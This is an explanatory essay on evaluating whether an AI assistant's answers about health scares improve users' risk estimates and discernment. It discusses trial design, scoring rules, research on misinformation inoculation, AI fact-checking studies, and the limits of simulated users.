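Suppose the grader passes 90% of the good answers and 20% of the bad ones. If it passes 76% of an assistant's answers, the true share of good ones is (76 − 20) ÷ (90 − 20), or 80%. Suppose a second assistant writes longer answers, and the grader passes 40% of its bad ones because they look thorough. If the grader also passes 76% of this assistant's answers overall, only 72% of them are good. The auditor needs a separate sample for each assistant, or the wordier one will appear just as good.

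## Measuring whether users end up better calibrated

An answer can pass every item in an audit and still leave the user with the wrong idea. For example, the reply about velroot tea, the invented herbal drink, gave yearly risks of 4 in 10,000 for drinkers and 1 in 10,000 for other people. One user may remember only "four times as likely". Another may mistake the yearly figure for a lifetime one. Someone who was already frightened may decide that so many numbers mean the risk is serious. Scoring the answer again would not reveal these misunderstandings, so researchers have to ask users what they believe before and after they read it.

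### A randomised trial

Researchers could show each participant six posts about health scares, some real and some unfounded. For each scare, participants estimate the risk and say how sure they are. A computer then randomly assigns them to ask the assistant about the scares, read fact sheets, or get no information. Everyone answers the same questions again immediately afterward and two weeks later.

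The trial needs the group with no information because people's answers shift anyway. In the experiment reported in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), people who got replies from a chatbot moved 0.35 points towards the truth on the researchers' scale, while people who got none moved 0.1 points. Without that comparison, the researchers would have credited the chatbot with 0.35 points instead of 0.25. Comparing the assistant with the fact sheets shows whether it adds anything to ordinary written advice, which it did not clearly do in the HPV vaccine trial.

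Participants should type their own questions to the assistant, because real users often leave out details it needs. The researchers should keep the conversations and score the replies as an auditor would. Then, if a participant ends up with a wrong belief, the researchers can check whether the assistant gave a bad answer or the participant misread a good one.

A study of smoking provides a good model for the risk questions. In *Perceptions of health risks of cigarette smoking*, Krosnick, Malhotra and colleagues (2017) asked Americans to imagine 1,000 randomly chosen adults who had never smoked and say how many would get lung cancer in their lifetimes. They then asked the same question about 1,000 adults who had smoked a pack a day for 20 years from the age of 20. Finally, they asked respondents how certain they were that the two groups differed. For the tea, the questions would be about 10,000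 daily drinkers and 10,000 other people over one year.

Asking about both groups matters because people can overestimate an absolute risk while underestimating the relative risk. In a telephone survey, current and former smokers guessed on average that 480 in 1,000 pack-a-day smokers would get lung cancer, when the researchers put the true figure at about 30. Yet three-quarters of respondents underestimated the relative risk, because they also guessed far too high for people who had never smoked. An assistant might correct only one of these errors.

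About a fifth of respondents in that survey answered exactly 500 for the smokers. Some of them probably had no idea and meant "fifty-fifty". The trial can offer "I don't know" as an answer and then ask anyone who chooses it for a best guess, so that researchers can analyse those guesses separately.

After two weeks, the researchers should also ask whether people stopped drinking the tea, gave up a medicine or saw a doctor. Intentions are easier to collect, but people don't always act on them. Better estimates may not change behaviour either. In all three of Krosnick and colleagues' surveys, people who believed the relative risk was larger were more likely to have quit smoking, while beliefs about the absolute risk predicted quitting poorly. People may have changed their beliefs after they quit, so this doesn't show that relative figures make people quit. But the finding is a good reason to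 measure behaviour directly rather than infer it from the estimates.

### Setting the reference values

Each estimate needs a reference value, the figure that the best evidence supports. Specialists should set this value before the trial starts, and it should cover the same people, harm and period as the question.

Krosnick and colleagues asked how many people would get lung cancer, but had to take their reference answer of about 3% from deaths. They cite a study in which about 74% of people with lung cancer died of it within 13 years, so the share who get it would be nearer 4%. The difference hardly matters when the median guess is 50%, but it would if the researchers wanted to know whether someone who guessed 4% was right.

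When the evidence supports only a range, such as 1 to 3 in 1,000, the researchers can count any estimate inside it as correct and measure other errors from the nearest end. If the plausible range is very wide, say more than a factor of ten, they should leave the scare out of this part of the trial. They can include processed meat, with 6 and 7 in 100 as its reference values, but must leave out microplastics and the effect of melatonin on heart failure because nobody knows the size of either risk.

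Leaving out unsettled scares excludes many of the questions people really ask. The researchers can partly make up for this by including yes-or-no claims about the current evidence, such as "Scientists have established that melatonin causes heart failure." A participant who thinks this is probably true has misunderstood the evidence, even if later research shows that melatonin does cause heart failure.

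### Errors in risk estimates

The researchers can measure the error in an estimate on a logarithmic scale:

- error = log10(estimate ÷ reference)

An estimate ten times too high has an error of +1, one that is double the true value has an error of +0.30, and one ten times too low has an error of −1. Positive errors are false alarms, and negative errors are false reassurance.

Error is measured on a logarithmic scale because subtraction would hide most false reassurance about rare harms. If the true risk is 1 in 1,000, a guess of 5 in 100 is 4.9 percentage points too high, while a guess of 1 in 10,000 is only 0.09 points too low, even though it is wrong by a factor of ten.

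Averages can also mislead, because the average error can fall while some users' estimates get worse. Suppose an assistant tells everyone that a supplement harms about 1 in 1,000 users. That is right for user A, who had guessed 50 in 1,000 and now says 2 in 1,000. User B has a kidney disease that raises the risk to 10 in 1,000. B had the right figure before asking and now says 1 in 1,000.

| | True risk | Estimate before | Estimate after | Error before | Error after |
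|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 1 in 1,000 | 5 in 100 | 2 in 1,000 | +1.70 | +0.30 |
| User B | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Mean signed error | | | | +0.85 | −0.35 |
| Mean absolute error | | | | 0.85 | 0.65 |

The mean signed error keeps the plus and minus signs, and the mean absolute error ignores them. Both moved closer to zero, so a developer could report that users became more accurate. But B, who has the higher risk, went from a correct estimate to one ten times too low. The researchers should also report what share of users' estimates got worse, which here is half, and give separate results for people at high risk.

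The researchers need both the signed and the absolute average error. Errors of +1 and −1 cancel out in the signed average, and the absolute average doesn't show whether the assistant frightened or reassured people.

Zero has no logarithm, so researchers could count an estimate of "0 in 10,000" as half a case in 10,000. They should choose this rule before they see the data and check that another reasonable rule gives the same result.

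### Yes-or-no claims and confidence

For a claim that is either true or false, participants give the probability that it is true, and the researchers use the Brier score:

- Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a person gives a claim and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. The claim that the measles vaccine causes autism is false, so a parent who gives it a 60% chance scores 0.36. If the parent says 10% after talking to the assistant, the score falls to 0.01. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

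People get the best (lowest) expected score by stating what they believe. If someone is 70% sure of a claim and says 70%, their expected score is 0.21. If they exaggerate and say 100%, it is 0.30.

The same score also works for people's confidence in their risk estimates. Participants give the probability that their estimate is within a factor of three of the reference value. User A's final estimate is within that range, so if A is 60% sure, the score is 0.16. User B's is outside it, so if B is 90% sure, the score is 0.81. Because B is confident in a wrong estimate, B is less likely to check with a doctor.

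The Brier score works poorly for risk estimates when the harm is rare. Guesses of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would get almost the same score, even though the second is ten times the first.

### Discernment

An answer may leave people calmer without helping them tell real dangers from unfounded scares. A simple measure of discernment is the share of real dangers people judge dangerous, minus the share of unfounded scares they judge dangerous. The figures in this table are invented.

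| | Real dangers judged dangerous | Unfounded scares judged dangerous | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| After an answer that calms people about everything | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| After an answer that helps people tell them apart | 80% | 20% | 60 points |

The calming answer made people dismiss more of the real dangers as well as more of the unfounded scares, so they got no better at telling the two apart. As in an audit, testing only unfounded scares would miss this and make the answer look like a success.

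Many studies ask people for ratings instead, for example from 1 (harmless) to 7 (very dangerous), and subtract the average rating for one kind of item from the average for the other. *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2023) shows that this difference depends heavily on how people use the scale. In the paper's model, people who spread their ratings across all seven points had a difference of 1.00, while people with the same ability who mostly chose 1 or 7 had a difference of 2.18.

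They recommend a measure called the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen real danger gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen unfounded scare, counting ties as half. It depends mostly on the order of the ratings, not their size. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discernment gives 1.

Suppose a user rates three real dangers 6, 5 and 3, and three unfounded scares 4, 2 and 2. The danger has the higher rating in eight of the nine possible danger-scare pairs, so the area under the ROC curve is 8 ÷ 9, or 0.89. If an answer lowers every rating by one point, the area is still 0.89. If it instead makes the user more emphatic, with ratings of 7, 6 and 3 for the dangers and 4, 1 and 1 for the scares, the difference between the averages rises from 2.0 to 3.3, but the area stays at 0.89 because the order of the six items hasn't changed.

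### When people learn to doubt everything

Research on misinformation suggests that training can make people more suspicious of news without making them better judges of it. *Bad News* and *Go Viral!* are online games that try to "inoculate" players against fake news by exposing them to a weakened form of it and teaching them the tricks people use to write it. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five earlier studies of these games. They found that players became more likely to call any news item false, but no better at telling true from false when the items were comparable.

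*Mixed news about the Bad News Game* reports four replications by teams of psychology students, who used more true tweets than the study they were repeating. The game lowered belief in false tweets each time, but it lowered belief in true ones by as much or nearly as much. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that doubting the truth can do more harm than believing a falsehood. For example, they say that people who reject sound evidence about vaccines may endanger others, while the main risk from people who believe that phone masts cause COVID-19 is damage to the masts.

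Researchers who favour inoculation have since replied with a much larger analysis. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 people. They found that games and videos improved discernment without making people more sceptical overall.

The psychologist Tom Stafford writes in *Helping people spot misinformation* that the new analysis moved him towards thinking that inoculation works, but he points out that all 33 experiments come from one extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as fake stories that are unrealistically easy to spot, having more of them doesn't help. That seems a fair reason to wait for larger studies by other groups.

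Stafford also cites an independent 2022 experiment in which about 6,100 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong saw social media posts with fact-checks, tips for spotting misinformation, or news about how misinformation spreads. In the United States and Poland, most of these made people less likely to believe true claims as well as false ones. Stafford summarises the result as more scepticism without better discernment. That summary is too imprecise for fact-checks, which did improve discernment in the United States, although the tips and news coverage didn't. The American effects had disappeared a week later, so researchers who question participants only once can mistake a brief effect for a lasting one.

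The results for fact-checks are encouraging for assistants, since an answer about one specific claim is closer to a fact-check than to a general warning. People may also need practice, as Leder, Schellinger and colleagues found in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* that inoculation games worked better with exercises that told players whether they had judged items correctly. Most of this research is about news and politics, though, and people may judge a warning about their own food differently.

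### Fact-checks written by AI

A fact-checking model can be right about nearly every false claim without improving its readers' judgement. For *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) recruited 2,159 Americans and showed them 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others whether they would share it. In both groups, some saw no fact-checks, some saw fact-checks by people, some saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, and some could choose whether to see ChatGPT's.

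ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false. Yet people who saw its fact-checks were no better at telling true headlines from false ones. Their discernment was 4.5 points lower than that of people who saw none, with a confidence interval from 10.0 points lower to 0.9 points higher. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points, mostly by making readers more willing to believe true headlines.

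ChatGPT did much worse on the true headlines. It labeled only 3 of the 20 as true and 4 as false, and gave uncertain answers for the other 13. When it labeled a true headline as false, belief in that headline fell by about 13 points. When it gave an uncertain answer about a false headline, belief rose by 9 points, but there were only two such headlines, so the result could easily depend on their content.

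The experiment compared accurate fact-checks with inaccurate ones as much as it compared people with AI, so it doesn't show that people ignore or resent advice from a machine. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalysed the data, puts ChatGPT's accuracy on the headlines at only 52% if "unsure" counts as a wrong answer. The human fact-checks were presumably right about nearly all of them.

People who chose to see ChatGPT's fact-checks were 29 points more likely to believe false headlines that it had correctly called false than people who chose not to. The fact-checks may not have caused this difference, because those who looked may already have been more inclined to believe the headlines. For the same reason, a developer can't learn much by comparing customers who use an assistant with those who don't.

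DeVerna has since called that version of ChatGPT "now outdated", in PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*, and noted that participants saw only a single response. A newer study by He, Horne and Nevo (2026), *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Chatbots*, addresses both points. In it, 705 Americans discussed headlines with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 that could search the web. Trust in true headlines rose and trust in false ones fell, even when the researchers had given the chatbot political views opposed to the user's.

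However, the chatbot also changed people's trust when it was wrong or reached no conclusion. He and colleagues had everyone rate the headlines, talk to the chatbot and rate them again. They had no control group that rated the headlines twice without help, so some of the change may have come from answering twice or from guessing what the researchers hoped to see.

In both experiments, people tended to follow the fact-check, so its accuracy on true claims matters as much as its accuracy on false ones. In later work, described in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, DeVerna tested 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims and found that giving them selected evidence improved their fact-checking. That should help readers too, but only another trial with readers could confirm it.

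### Training a model on its readers' forecasts

Developers could also use readers' beliefs to train a model. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) call a model "linguistically calibrated" if people who read its text can make well-calibrated forecasts. Of the answers readers think have a 40% chance of being right, for example, 40% should be right. Under this definition, a model's calibration depends on who reads its text.

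They trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, in two steps. First, they had it write many paragraphs on the same topic and had another model summarise them in one. If nine out of ten paragraphs gave the same answer, the summary would give that answer with about 90% confidence. They then trained Llama to write paragraphs like the summaries.

In the second step, Llama wrote a paragraph and a simulated reader used it to forecast the answer to a related question. Llama's reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer. The reward was −0.5 if that probability was 60%, and −3.0 if it was 5%. A paragraph that confidently led the reader to a wrong answer therefore scored much lower than one that expressed doubt.

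On trivia questions, readers' confidence matched their accuracy much better with this model than with models trained only to be factual, and their accuracy was about as good or better. This held for human readers, and simulated readers gave similar results on science and biomedical questions. The model had learned to write sentences such as "I estimate with 75% confidence that he has worked as a chief designer".

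Band and colleagues told their readers to ignore anything they already knew. This isolates the effect of the text, but someone who asks about a health scare has usually just read a frightening post and can't set it aside. The questions also had known answers, so a developer who wanted to train an assistant this way for health scares would need many scares with reference values. The developer could then reward the model when a reader's estimate came close to the reference value. OpenAI's Model Spec discourages stating confidence as a percentage, such as 75%, unless the user asks for it, so the model would have to learn to convey doubt in other ways.

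Later work has mostly moved away from studying readers. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues describe two ideas from 2025, "epistemic calibration" and "faithful uncertainty". Both concern whether a model's wording matches its internal confidence. Eikema and colleagues, who proposed faithful uncertainty, also developed a training method that improved how models hedge. Checking this match is useful, and cheaper because there are no readers to recruit. But a model would pass even if it was 95% confident in something false and said so, or if nobody noticed its hedges.

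### Simulated users

Band and colleagues' simulated readers agreed closely with real ones, so a developer might hope to run the whole trial without people. A language model could simulate 10,000 worried users overnight for very little money.

Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, tested this idea with data from an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. About half also saw an AI's label, such as "inaccurate" or "somewhat accurate". The researchers gave three models a short description of each participant, including their politics, and asked what rating that person would give.

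All three models reproduced the finding that labels changed the ratings, but the size of the effect differed between them. For the real participants, labels accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in ratings that other factors didn't explain. The figure was about 0.2% for GPT-5.2, but 16.8% for Llama 3.2, a much smaller model, which is more than 50 times too high. A developer with only Llama's results would have concluded that labels have a large effect on people's judgement.

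Llama's errors would have been hard to detect without the human data. Its pattern of changes across headlines and political groups correlated fairly well with the human pattern, at 0.72, so its answers would have looked plausible.

Simulations are also worse at showing who benefits. Hoq and Weninger cite research in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in published psychology experiments, but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, where an effect differs between groups or situations. There would be an interaction if an answer calmed people who are too frightened but harmed people at high risk, as with users A and B.

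Health scares are also hard to study with simulated users. A model playing a frightened parent was probably trained on thousands of pages about the measles vaccine, and may move to the right answer more easily than the parent would. It also processes every word of a long reply, which a parent may not, and it takes no real actions, such as throwing medicine away, that researchers could ask about two weeks later.

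Band and colleagues' readers had the easier task of working out what a paragraph implied, and simulated users are well suited to that. A developer could use them to find replies where readers might mistake a yearly risk for a lifetime one, and fix these before recruiting anyone. The estimate of how much the assistant helps should come from real people.

### How many people to test

A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is:

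- people per group = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ smallest difference worth detecting)²

DeVerna and colleagues' figures imply that the standard deviation for discernment, which measures how much people vary, is roughly 30 to 36 points. A trial would therefore need between 576 and about 830 people in each group to have about an 80% chance of detecting a real change of 5 points. Their experiment had about 270, so its result for ChatGPT was compatible with a sizeable harm or a tiny benefit.

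If a fifth of the participants don't return after two weeks, the researchers need to recruit 720 people per group instead of 576, or 2,160 for all three groups. They can recruit fewer if they adjust for each person's first answers. If the first and later answers have a correlation of 0.7, the trial needs only about half as many people.

Detecting a change in behaviour usually takes more participants than detecting a change in beliefs. The trial would need about 700 people per group to detect a rise from 10% to 15% in the share who throw away a recalled spice, and far more for rarer actions.

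Recruiting more people doesn't make up for testing too few scares. With only two real dangers, one badly worded post could decide the result, as may have happened with the two false headlines for which ChatGPT gave uncertain answers. A better design is to prepare 60 scares and show each participant six at random.

### Demand effects and satisfaction ratings

Participants often guess what a study is for and give the answers they think the researchers want. If every post in the trial is a false scare, they will soon realise they are supposed to become less worried. Including real dangers makes the study's purpose harder to guess. Comparison with the fact-sheet group also helps, because its members feel much the same pressure to show they have learned something.

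People can also repeat a number without believing it. Someone who has just read "1 in 1,000" may type it back correctly and still be terrified. To check for this, the researchers can add a question that the text doesn't answer directly, such as which of two products the participant would rather give to a child. The questions after two weeks also help, especially if they come in a survey that doesn't mention the assistant.

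The first round of questions can affect people by making them look for numbers they would otherwise have ignored. To check, the researchers can skip that round for a random quarter of participants and see whether their final answers differ from everyone else's.

Developers can already ask users whether an answer was helpful, which is much easier than measuring calibration. Users' ratings sometimes rise with their accuracy. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, people who had received the chatbot's replies became more accurate and were also more likely to say they felt better informed. But when Farmer and colleagues tested two versions of the BBC's mushroom story, readers found them about equally clear and interesting, even though one version left its readers with much larger errors. Users can't easily rate an answer's accuracy when they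 don't know the truth, and they may prefer an answer that matches their beliefs.

A trial can show how far to trust these ratings. If participants rate each answer before they give their second estimate, the researchers can check whether the highest-rated answers also produced the smallest errors. They should check this separately for real dangers, because a user who is wrongly told there is nothing to worry about may be very satisfied.
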